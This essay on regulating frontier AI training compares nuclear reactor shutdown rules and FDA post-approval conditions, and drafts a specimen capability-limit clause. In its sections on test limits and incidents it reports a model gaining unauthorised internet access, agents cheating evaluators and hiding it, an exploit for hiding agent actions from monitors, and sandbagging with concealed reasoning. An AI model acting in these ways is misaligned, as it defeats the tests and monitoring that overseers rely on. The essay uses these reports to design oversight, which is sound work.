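Shutting down a reactor carries some risk. The NRC's enforcement manual, which the Technical Specifications Task Force quotes, describes full power and cold shutdown as the two safest conditions for a plant and warns that moving between them can increase risk. Staff have to operate a wide range of equipment in a few hours, and rushing makes mistakes more likely. This argument is the basis for most of the flexibility in the system.

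If following the specifications would force a needless shutdown, the NRC can agree not to enforce them for a short time, which it calls enforcement discretion. An operator that needs 80 hours to repair a diesel generator under a 72-hour limit might ask for an extra eight. Unless the NRC agrees before the 72 hours run out, the plant still has to shut down. Used this way, discretion prevents needless shutdowns without weakening the limit much. If officials granted nearly every request, the limit would weaken because operators would plan on having longer.

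An operator whose license allows risk-informed completion times can calculate a longer repair time from the state of the whole plant, up to a maximum of 30 days. If something else breaks, the operator has to recalculate within 12 hours at most. Suppose the first calculation allows 240 hours to repair a diesel generator, and a pump fails at hour 200. If the new limit is 180 hours, the time has already run out and the operator must begin the shutdown steps.

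On the illustrative numbers above, loosening the limit from 72 hours to 30 days with one diesel would raise the chance of losing all power from about 1 in 180,000 to about 1 in 18,000. The NRC justifies this on the grounds that the operator uses approved methods and must account for other failures, which a fixed 72-hour limit does not do. Nuclear engineers can calculate this risk because they have decades of data on how often pumps and diesels fail. An AI developer has no similar data, so a risk-informed extension would in effect let the developer choose its own deadline.

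The task force also wanted to relax LCO 3.0.3. Its 2021 draft would have given operators 24 hours instead of one before they had to begin a shutdown, if the problem was unplanned and they assessed and managed the risk. In a July notice, the NRC (2006) had invited comments on a related change for plants designed by Combustion Engineering. The many unfinished shutdowns partly support allowing more time, since it would have let some operators complete a repair without disturbing the reactor.

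However, LCO 3.0.3 often applies because every copy of a safety system has failed. Under the draft, for example, a plant could run for up to a day after losing both of the systems that spray water inside the containment building during an accident. The draft would always have required a shutdown for serious failures in the plant's electrical distribution, which affect normal operation. For the other systems, it makes sense only if a rushed shutdown is more dangerous than a day without the system.

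A less controversial change lets many operators stop at hot shutdown to make repairs, as in the diesel example, instead of cooling the plant completely. In July 2009 the NRC asked the Technical Specifications Task Force to revise its version for Combustion Engineering plants so that operators could not use it to start up with broken equipment. The corrected change spares plants some unnecessary cooling without extending how long they can generate power with faulty equipment.

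The backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, restricts the NRC rather than the operator. The agency generally may not impose a new requirement on an existing plant unless it would substantially increase safety and the benefit justifies the cost. Exceptions include changes needed for adequate protection of the public. The rule leaves existing limits in place but makes them harder to tighten. For reactors, whose basic design changes slowly, it protects companies from expensive demands with little benefit. It would be a poor fit for AI licenses, at least at first. Under such a rule, a regulator that wanted to add containment rules after the Hugging Face breach might have spent months proving they were worth the cost.

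### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. On July 1, 2026, the agency unveiled a large part of its response, a proposed rule of just over 550 pages titled *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said it "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism," according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The agency estimates that the rule would save it and the industry a net $1.86 billion, or about $800 million with future savings discounted at 7 percent a year.

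The proposal would loosen 50.59 in two ways. Operators could use numerical risk results to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident or the likelihood of a malfunction, which might well remove some pointless reviews. They could also change some of their methods of analysis without NRC review, if they adopted an acceptable program for checking their models. The second change is more worrying, because the limits in the technical specifications come from the safety analysis. An operator still could not change a pressure limit without NRC approval, but it might use its own method to conclude that a weaker component would keep the plant within that limit.

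The proposal would also let applicants and operators suggest their own acceptance criteria in place of some prescriptive ones. It would set thresholds for when the NRC could demand changes to a reactor's design after construction begins, applying the backfit rule's reasoning at an earlier stage.

On November 3, the NRC published a separate final rule that speeds up hearings for people who challenge its licensing decisions. License amendments generally go on the track for applications with a 12-month schedule, and amendments that adopt approved changes to the standard specifications go on the fastest track, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*. The rule does not change what an operator must show to get an amendment, but opponents will probably have less time to find mistakes in an application.

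The NRC's Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules meant to suit any reactor technology, keeps the duty to shut down in almost the same words. According to the eCFR, a plant that does not meet a limiting condition must shut down or take a permitted remedial action.

Staff losses may matter more than the new rules. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports unusually high attrition at the NRC and a White House budget proposal that would cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people. A repair deadline works without them, because the operator has to shut down by default if the repair isn't finished in time, but exceptions need expert review. An agency that can't properly examine a request for enforcement discretion or an amendment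 may approve it to avoid blame for an idle plant.

### Where a training run differs from a reactor

The deadlines would be the easiest part to copy. A license could require two independent systems to monitor every RL run. If one failed, the developer would have an hour to confirm that the other worked and a day to repair the first. If it missed either deadline, it would have to save a checkpoint and halt the run. If both systems failed, it would have to halt the run immediately. OpenAI's rule that staff have 30 minutes to show an alarm is false already resembles such a condition. A license would make the rule binding because OpenAI could no longer rewrite it. Someone would also have to check the logs, as the NRC's resident inspectors do at nuclear plants.

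The developer would have more to lose from halting than a nuclear operator does. The illustrative reactor loses about $1 million a day, while the illustrative AI developer loses $17.8 million. A nuclear operator also sells the same electricity after an outage as before, but if a developer pauses for a month, a competitor may release a better model in the meantime. The sanctions would have to be correspondingly larger.

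A safety limit for the model itself is much harder to write. Coolant pressure has units, gauges show it continuously, and engineers know roughly how much the pipes can withstand. Nobody can yet measure a model's behavior this way, and there is no agreed list of accidents to derive a limit from. As with safety demonstrations, the definite requirements would mostly cover the equipment around the model, such as its monitors and network connections.

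Reactor operators also know what condition to aim for in an emergency. Cold shutdown still requires cooling, but engineers have analyzed it in detail, and the specifications list the equipment that has to keep working. Halting a training run is easier in one respect, because a saved checkpoint produces no heat and does nothing until somebody runs it. Developers would therefore have a weaker case for waivers than nuclear operators, who can point to the danger of the shutdown itself. (An exception is a model that a company uses to guard its own network, since switching it off could leave the network exposed.)

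But halting the training run doesn't contain anything that has already left it. Thieves may have the weights, other copies of the model may be running inside the company, and an escaped agent may have left programs running on someone else's computers. A license for AI training would have to define the safe state as well as require the developer to reach it. The definition would list the copies the developer must switch off, the connections it must cut and the outside systems it must check before it can restart.

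## Capability limits that would halt a training run

The nearest AI equivalent of a reactor's pressure limit is a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Several developers already have thresholds in their own safety policies. To put one in a license, a regulator would have to specify:

- the ability it limits;
- the test that measures this ability;
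- the margin for error;
- how often the developer must test;
- what the developer must do when the model reaches the limit;
- what has to happen before training can restart.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two levels for each, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI commits to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

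The other parts are looser. OpenAI makes an overall judgment based on expert assessments and automated tests, which have scores set in advance. It treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do, but doesn't specify how much to add. It has to test before deployment, but it tests a checkpoint during development only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk. The restart condition is the weakest part because, read literally, it would let OpenAI resume work once it had written down a Critical standard. Elsewhere the document requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, but its list of sample safeguards covers only the High level.

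The limit on self-improvement has a problem of its own. One way to reach Critical is for a model to speed up AI progress to five times the 2024 rate and sustain this for several months. By the time OpenAI could confirm that, the acceleration it wanted to control would have been under way for months. (A second test, whether the model amounts to a superhuman research scientist, could give an earlier warning.)

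### A specimen clause for a reinforcement learning run

Suppose a regulator decides that a model is too dangerous to train with tools, under ordinary containment, once it can break into 20 percent of a set of well-defended software systems by itself. This ability might grow by five percentage points between tests, and better prompting might reveal another five points that the testers missed. The limit should then be 20 − 5 − 5 = 10 percent. All these figures are invented, but they are enough to draft a clause:

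1. This condition applies to any RL run in which a frontier model uses software tools.
2. The holder saves a checkpoint before the run and after every five days of training. An evaluator that the regulator has approved gives each checkpoint 100 break-in tasks that neither the holder nor the model has seen. The evaluator tests a version that does not refuse such tasks and supplies the best tools available.
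3. A checkpoint passes if it solves four tasks or fewer, and fails if it solves 16 or more. It also fails if it tries to obtain the answers or leave the test environment. Any other result is inconclusive.
4. The holder may not start the run without a pass. During the run, it may train for 24 hours after saving each checkpoint. If it has no pass by then, it must halt the run, even if the evaluator caused the delay.
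5. After a fail, the holder must halt the run within one hour, cut off tool access for every copy of the model trained since the last pass, and notify the regulator.
6. After an inconclusive result, the evaluator sets 400 new tasks. The checkpoint passes if it solves 29 or fewer, and otherwise fails. The holder may not ask for another retest.
7. After a fail, the holder may restart from an earlier checkpoint that passed, once the regulator has accepted a new training plan. It may restart from the failed checkpoint only if outside testers have used that checkpoint to attack the containment without success, and the regulator has set a new limit.
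8. Only the regulator may waive or change these terms, in writing and before the relevant deadline.

The scores in item 3 depend on the size of the test. A model with a true success rate of 10 percent on such tasks would solve four or fewer out of 100 about 2 percent of the time, and 16 or more about 4 percent of the time. The retest gives a model at the limit another try, which raises its chance of passing to about 6 percent.

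Suppose a 30-day run has passed its first test, and on day 5 the new checkpoint solves three tasks. The evaluator reports this after 18 hours, and training continues without a pause.

The next checkpoint solves eight tasks, which is inconclusive. The holder has no pass when the 24 hours run out, so it halts the run. Testing on the 400 new tasks takes two more days. The model solves 21 of them and passes, but the halt has cost the illustrative developer about $36 million at $17.8 million a day. If the model had solved 34 tasks, it would have failed, even though 34 out of 400 is only 8.5 percent. A model at the 10 percent limit would solve 34 or fewer about 18 percent of the time, so a score of 34 would not be enough to conclude that the model is below the limit.

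After another five days of training, the checkpoint solves 22 of 100 tasks, and the license holder must halt the run within the hour. The ability appears to have grown by about 17 points since the last test, while the margin allowed for only five. The model may already be past the level the regulator considered dangerous. If the holder returns to the previous checkpoint, it will have to repeat five days of training at a cost of $89 million, in addition to the time lost while the run is halted. It will also have to explain the jump before the regulator accepts a new plan.

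The clause would also delay some safe models. A model that can solve only 3 percent of the tasks would solve five or more out of 100 on 18 percent of its tests. A 30-day run with six tests would therefore average about one inconclusive result, which would delay it by about two days. Using 400 tasks in every test would nearly eliminate these false alarms, but an evaluator would have trouble finding that many new tasks.

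Setting the numbers in advance also means that nobody has to choose them during a panic. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare rules of this kind to the ones that stop trading on a stock exchange when prices move too far, which the exchange sets while everyone is calm. They also argue that a power to stop is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. A regulator could require a drill before the run, in which the evaluator reports a false failure and measures how long the holder takes to halt.

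### Which company limits reach training

Company policies differ on whether a dangerous capability would halt development, deployment or both. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the nonprofit METR, compared the policies of 12 companies in December 2025. It found that six had conditions for halting both development and deployment: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Magic and NVIDIA had conditions only for halting development, and Naver, Amazon and xAI only for halting deployment. Cohere had neither.

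Meta makes one of the plainest commitments, which is to stop development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. OpenAI's High level mostly governs release, although it also requires security controls during development and, for cybersecurity, protection against misaligned models before large-scale internal use. OpenAI calls for a halt in development only at the Critical level.

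Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the version METR compared, sets Critical Capability Levels for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. A model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it would help people with low to medium resources cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. No test measures expected harm directly, so the company has to estimate who would try such an attack, how often they would succeed without the model, and how much the model would help. Two careful teams could therefore run the same tests on the same model and disagree about whether it had reached the level.

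Each company can also change its own policy, and all 12 documents provide for updates. OpenAI's framework is unusually clear about who can overrule its limits. The chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions and may accept any remaining risk. The internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it. The board may reverse these decisions.

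OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Safeguards could still decline gradually, because each company could stay slightly more protective than a competitor whose own standards were falling. A nuclear reactor operator may not lower its safeguards in response to poor safety at another plant.

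Companies can also disagree with outsiders about what a limit means. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released a new coding model, and that OpenAI disputed this. SB 53 requires companies to follow their published frameworks, so a court could settle the question, but the model was already on sale.

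### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Until early 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to halting development under certain conditions. Version 2.2 linked each capability threshold to a set of required safeguards, and METR counted it among the policies that set such conditions. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction.

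Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped the pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

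The case for the change is about competition. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the general problem that a company that pauses alone may fall far behind its rivals without making anyone safer. The pause could even increase the danger if the company was more careful than those that overtook it.

Critics reply that a promise with this exception is worth little. Amodei has said that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could almost always argue that it had no significant lead. It would also be judging its own lead when a pause would hurt it most. ARI concludes more broadly that those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them.

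Anthropic maintains that its commitment to scaling AI safely has not changed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). After giving up the pledge, it paused its higher-risk RL environments in the summer and postponed its next pretraining run to January. These decisions give its claim some support, and they suggest that a written promise is a poor predictor of whether a company will pause. But a competitor counting on Anthropic to stop would have had no way to make it do so.

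A license condition would largely answer the competitive argument within the United States, because every developer above the threshold would face the same limit, but it would not address competition from foreign developers. As Rosenbacke and colleagues note, Amodei has acknowledged that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how much democracies can slow down. A regulator would therefore face some of the pressure that led Anthropic to change its policy.

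### OpenAI's limits under pressure

OpenAI made four decisions in August and September 2026 that show how a company applies its limits when a valuable model is at stake.

| Date | Decision | Trigger | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls | Tests that could not rule out Critical cyber ability | Some training, testing and internal use |
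| September 1 | Designated Astra as Critical and limited access to its cyber functions | Further tests of the same ability | Part of the release |
| Late September | Paused training of its most capable models | A model's unauthorized internet access | RL training and internal use, until October 1 |
| September 28 (reported) | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests | The release |

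The August decision is the only one in which a capability limit affected training. OpenAI had already stopped some training after the Hugging Face breach, but for security reasons. Its evaluators could neither confirm nor rule out that Astra was Critical, and the company acted on that doubt. Under the specimen clause, an inconclusive result has the same effect.

But OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra. Axios reported that the company would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI let work continue wherever the new controls were in place. The framework allows this because the duty to halt lasts only until the company has specified a standard. OpenAI announced the stricter controls the day after its finding, so on a literal reading the duty to halt may have lasted less than a day. A license that copied this wording would have the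 same loophole. Requiring outside testers to attack the finished controls would close it.

The later evidence about Astra was strong. In expert-led assessments, it built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. It also combined several flaws it found in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI made the formal designation on September 1. Its largest RL run, which was to produce future versions of Astra, had restarted four days earlier, so the designation itself did not stop any training.

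The designation mostly affected what customers could buy. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 but initially limited its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters have to catch the rest. OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would also prevent some legitimate defensive work by agencies and businesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

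OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the access to September 2. The Press Trust of India had earlier given September 20, which fits better with a pause that OpenAI announced by September 25. The date matters for a license with a deadline, because OpenAI took about three weeks to widen the halt beyond the affected run if the access happened on September 2, but a few days at most if it happened on September 20.

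Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. Training resumed on October 1, but the public did not learn of this until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A test that tries to defeat the containment is a better restart condition than a written standard, though here OpenAI both ran the test and judged the result.

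OpenAI gave up a planned product when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows it will accept a real loss for safety reasons. In November OpenAI cited the decision as an example of holding back a model when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. But the model already existed by then, and OpenAI hoped to continue training its base model. A license condition on release alone would have had the same effect as OpenAI's own decision, while a condition on training would have made the company justify the further RL before it began.

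OpenAI has said since August that it is rewriting its framework because models are approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, a critic thought the Critical cyber threshold sounded extremely high. Less than a year and a half after publishing that version, OpenAI had a model that met the threshold. OpenAI has good reasons to revise limits written before anyone had seen such a model, but it will now choose the new ones with a Critical model on the market and more capable ones in training.

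### What the tests can miss

A capability limit is only as reliable as the test used to measure the capability, and the best models are starting to exceed what some tests can measure. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how much more the model can do. The result was also suspect because the training data might have included details of the flaws.

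OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

Twenty tasks are too few to show that a model is safe, though they can show that it is dangerous. By the arithmetic used for escape attempts, a model that solved none of them could still have a true success rate of about 14 percent, which is above the 10 percent limit in the specimen clause. An evaluator would need at least 29 new tasks to certify even a model that solved nothing, and 100 or more to allow for a few successes. Finding that many for every checkpoint would take a lot of work. A regulator might have to pay security researchers for unpublished flaws and keep the flaws secret from the AI developer, even though the makers of the affected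 software would want to fix them at once.

A model can also do badly on a test because nobody has found the best way to use it. Another prompt, better tools or more time may reveal an ability the test missed. OpenAI tries to miss fewer abilities by testing at the model's highest settings, with refusals removed and the best available software around it. The specimen clause's margin allows five points for whatever the evaluator still misses, but nobody has a reliable way to derive that number.

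The hardest case is a model that recognizes a test and deliberately does worse, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model can solve 30 percent of the break-in tasks but deliberately fails nine in ten of those, it will score 3 percent and pass. A larger test would not help, because it would still measure how the model behaves in tests rather than what it can do.

There is evidence that current models could sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform on evaluations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do so undetected when researchers pushed it to evade its monitors. Astra was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there, so reading that reasoning is a less reliable check than it was. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages inside ordinary text. These results mostly come from tests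 in which people told the model to evade detection, so they show that a model can sandbag if it tries but are much weaker evidence that one has done so of its own accord. Overall, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol.

Under OpenAI's framework, if a model might be sandbagging, the company must either find a test that overcomes this or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. This rule is sensible in principle, but a developer would be reluctant to admit that the upper estimate was needed, because it could make nearly every advanced model fail.

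Reinforcement learning offers an additional check. It rewards a model for solving tasks, so the model's success rate during training should be a fair guide to what it can do. If a model solves 30 percent of similar tasks in training but 3 percent in the evaluation, the evaluator should treat the result as a failure. The license holder would have to give the evaluator its training logs, and the check would not work for abilities that the training never rewarded.

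Cheating distorts results in the other direction, since a model that steals the answers may look better at the task than it is. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The specimen clause treats an attempt to cheat as a fail because a model that attacks its own test has shown it is unsafe to train with tools, whatever its score would have been.

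Developers also improve their tests. In a September 22 note to Astra's system card, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that it had updated some alignment evaluations since Astra's release and added the model's results on the new versions. Publishing the new results was right, but if a developer changed a test during a training run, nobody could tell whether a lower score came from the model or the test. A license should have the evaluator run both the old and new versions on at least one checkpoint.

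### Computing power, ability or incidents as the trigger

Because of these weaknesses, a regulator might want to base a halt on something easier to observe, such as the amount of computation in a run or an incident that has already happened.

| Trigger | False alarms | Missed dangers | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Large runs that produce harmless models | Small models with dangerous abilities | Stop just below the line |
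| Measured ability | Unlucky scores by safe models | Abilities that the test misses or the model hides | Test with weak tools or easy-to-forget cases |
| Observed incidents | Minor faults and mistaken alerts | Abilities that have not yet caused harm, and harm that nobody notices | Monitor less, or classify incidents as minor |

A developer can forecast how much computation a training run will use, and an inspector can check the figure against the size of the cluster and the number of days. But computation is a poor measure of danger. A limit of 10^26 operations would stop a huge model that was poor at hacking and miss a small one that specialized in it, as o1-mini's performance in coding already suggested. Such a limit also becomes outdated as developers learn to do more with the same computation. OpenAI uses computation thresholds in its Frontier Governance Framework, but its Preparedness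 Framework does not depend on them.

Incidents are persuasive evidence because they show, without a statistical test, that a model can do something such as break out of its environment. They also make it easier for managers to accept a halt, and they prompted both the summer and September RL pauses. But by the time an incident occurs, the damage may already have happened, so waiting for one would be reckless with a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

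A developer also has to notice the incident. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One was an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. If a license halts runs only after incidents, a company with poor monitoring will appear to have a better record than one with good monitoring. The license would therefore have to set a minimum standard for monitoring and count attempts as well as successful breaches.

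Of the three triggers, only measured ability can warn of a specific danger before it causes harm, but it also depends most on the tester's skill and honesty. A regulator could reduce that dependence by using each trigger for what it does best. It would use computing power to decide which runs need testing and test results to decide whether a run may continue, and it would halt a run immediately after a serious incident, whatever the model's latest score.

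The computing threshold could then be fairly low, perhaps a tenth of what the largest runs use, because a company that crossed it with a harmless model would have to test it but wouldn't have to stop training. Specialized models below that threshold would still not be covered. The regulator could partly fix this by also requiring tests for any run, however small, that rewards a model for breaking into software.

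## What FDA conditions of approval made drug companies do

A capability limit stops a training run when a test result is bad or missing. The FDA can likewise use a clinical hold to keep an unsafe trial from starting, but it often lets a company sell a drug that looks promising enough and supply some of the evidence later. Public records going back to the 1990s show how often companies then delivered that evidence. These records are a good guide to what might happen if an AI license let a developer train first and prove safety afterward.

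### Three conditions and the cost of breaking them

Since 1992 the FDA has offered accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious conditions. A company normally has to show that its drug helps patients, such as by prolonging their lives. Under accelerated approval it can instead rely on a surrogate endpoint, such as a shrinking tumor, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. In return it must run a confirmatory trial to verify the benefit, as ICER's *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026) explains. The company and the FDA agree on a completion date, and the company usually sells the drug in the meantime. If the trial fails, or the company doesn't pursue it diligently, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

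The FDA requires other studies after approval. A 2007 law lets it order a study of a serious risk, and other rules make companies test many drugs in children. A company that misses the schedule for a safety study without good cause breaks the law, and the FDA can try to stop sales or seek a fine. Before inflation adjustments, the fines start at $250,000 and can't exceed $10 million in one proceeding. As of 2024, the FDA had weaker sanctions for late pediatric studies and could not fine a company or withdraw its drug over one.

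A risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) applies for as long as the drug is on sale. The strictest ones allow a pharmacy to dispense a drug only if the patient meets a stated condition, such as having had a recent blood test. A company that breaches its REMS risks the same fines, but the more immediate penalty is a lost sale, because the pharmacy can't dispense the drug without a record that the patient met the condition.

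### How many studies are late

*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications*, a 2022 report by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, covers the 278 accelerated approvals that the FDA's drug center granted between 1992 and 2021. Of these, 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of the 104, at least one trial was past its original completion date. Four had trials that were more than five years late, including one that was nearly 12 years late.

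Changes in standard treatment and in the drug's ownership were among the main causes, according to BioPharma Dive. Approval can also slow a trial, because patients who can get the drug from their doctor have little reason to join a study that might give them a placebo.

A company can keep selling a drug while its required trial is late. The inspector general estimated that Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials, an average of about $250 million per drug per year. Even the $10 million maximum fine for a late safety study would equal only about 15 days of the two programs' average spending on one of these drugs. Losing the approval would cost a company far more, but the threat was remote. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the FDA had never used its expedited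 procedure to withdraw such a drug, even when a required trial had been outstanding for nearly 13 years.

The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* gives the most recent full count and covers all required studies still open on September 30, 2024.

| Required study | Open | Off schedule | Share off schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory trials after accelerated approval | 113 | 19 | 17% |
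| Safety studies | 885 | 218 | 25% |
| Pediatric studies | 620 | 252 | 41% |
| Studies of drugs approved on animal evidence | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,636 | 489 | 30% |

Nearly all the off-schedule studies were "delayed," meaning behind their original timetable. The FDA counts a study as delayed even if it has since agreed that the company needs more time, except that a pediatric study gets a new due date when the agency formally grants an extension. Pediatric studies have the weakest sanctions and the worst record, but children are also hard to recruit for trials, so the sanctions may not be the reason.

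The 30 percent figure makes companies look more punctual than they are, because it counts studies that aren't due to start yet as on schedule. Without those 616 studies, 48 percent of the required studies were off schedule. A generous original timetable also makes a study look punctual. Jerry Avorn, a professor of medicine at Harvard, notes in CenterWatch's *Nearly One-Quarter of Postmarket Trial Reports Were Late or Not Filed* that timeliness depends on the schedule the FDA originally negotiated.

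Some studies never produce an answer. Of the 1,553 drug-center studies open in September 2007, companies and the FDA had closed 98 percent by the end of 2024, according to the FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*. But the FDA had closed 406 of them by releasing the company from its obligation. The agency does this when a study is no longer feasible or useful, or when the company has withdrawn the drug. These can be good reasons, but the longer a company delays a study, the more likely it is that one of them will apply.

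Most accelerated approvals are eventually confirmed. Friends of Cancer Research's *30 Years of Accelerated Approval* counted 344 combinations of a drug and a use. The FDA had converted 54 percent to full approval, 13 percent had been withdrawn, and 32 percent were still waiting. Requiring evidence after approval therefore works much of the time, if slowly. It works worst when the evidence is unfavorable and the company wants to keep selling the drug.

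### Avastin and Makena

In February 2008 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Genentech's Avastin for advanced breast cancer. The drug was already approved for other cancers. In the supporting trial, it had delayed tumor growth by about five and a half months. In November 2009 Genentech submitted two further trials, which found much shorter delays and no evidence that patients lived longer. The FDA's outside advisers voted 12 to 1 in July 2010 to remove the breast cancer use, and the agency proposed doing so in December. Genentech asked for a hearing, which was held in June 2011 and ended with a unanimous vote against the company. Commissioner Margaret Hamburg revoked the approval for breast cancer on November 18, 2011.

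Makena, which the FDA approved in February 2011 to prevent premature birth, took longer. Its confirmatory trial finished 64 months behind schedule, according to MedPath's *FDA Watchdog Report Reveals One-Third of Accelerated Approval Drugs Lack Confirmatory Trial*. In March 2019 the drug's owner, AMAG Pharmaceuticals, announced that the trial of about 1,700 women had found no benefit. Advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal that October, and the FDA proposed withdrawal in October 2020. The drug's new owner, Covis, contested the proposal at a hearing in October 2022, where advisers voted 14 to 1 against the drug. The FDA withdrew the approval on April 6, 2023.

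| Stage | Avastin | Makena |
|---|---|---|
| Failed evidence to first advisers' vote | 8 months | 8 months |
| Vote to FDA's proposal | 5 months | 11 months |
| Proposal to end of hearing | 6 months | 24 months |
| Hearing to final decision | 5 months | 6 months |
| Total | 24 months | 49 months |

Procedure took up nearly all of this time. In both cases the company kept its approval during the dispute, so it could keep selling the drug for as long as the dispute lasted. If Makena's trial had finished on time and the FDA had acted at once, the drug would have left the market about 113 months (more than nine years) earlier.

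The FDA had also accepted weak evidence at the start. The inspector general later reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and had concerns about three, which the FDA had granted despite objections from its own reviewers or advisers, according to HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*. MedPath's *Inspector General Questions FDA's Accelerated Approval for Biogen, Sarepta Drugs* identifies them as Makena, Aduhelm (for Alzheimer's) and Exondys (for muscular dystrophy). Exondys was still on sale eight years after its 2016 approval, although its confirmatory trial had not yet provided evidence that it worked. An agency may be more willing to approve a doubtful application if it knows more evidence is coming.

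### The 2022 reform

In December 2022, while the Makena case was still open, Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), which lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves the drug. Companies must report progress every six months instead of once a year, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The law also made failing to pursue the trial diligently a separate violation. It replaced the long hearing on withdrawing a drug with written notice, a chance to meet the commissioner or a deputy, public comment and a written appeal.

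Even if the new procedure had eliminated Makena's 24-month wait for a hearing, the drug would have stayed on sale for two years after the failed trial. Requiring the trial to be under way before approval probably matters more. Under the FDA's draft guidance, enrollment must have begun and the company must have a credible completion date. The requirement applies when a company is most eager to cooperate, since it can't sell the drug until it has enrolled its first patients.

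Few early results are available. McGuireWoods' *Rethinking FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* describes two draft guidance documents, one on withdrawals and one on trials under way. As of May 2026, the FDA had not published its final guidance on the reformed pathway (Clinical Leader, 2026). The FDA's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report* for 2025 lists three meetings and 14 new approvals by December 4, but gives no figure for late trials.

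Two encouraging comparisons are weak evidence that the reform worked. CenterWatch reported almost three dozen accelerated approval trials off schedule in fiscal 2020, against 19 in 2024, but the FDA warns against comparing years because the group of open studies keeps changing. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, a conference study, found that the median time to full approval fell from 45.9 months in 1992–2014 to 33.6 months in 2015–2025, but most of the later period came before the reform. If the study grouped drugs by the date of their first approval, the recent group would also leave out slow trials that haven't finished yet. Withdrawals had also started to rise before the law passed. Half of those the inspector general counted had happened since January 2021.

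### A blood test before each sale

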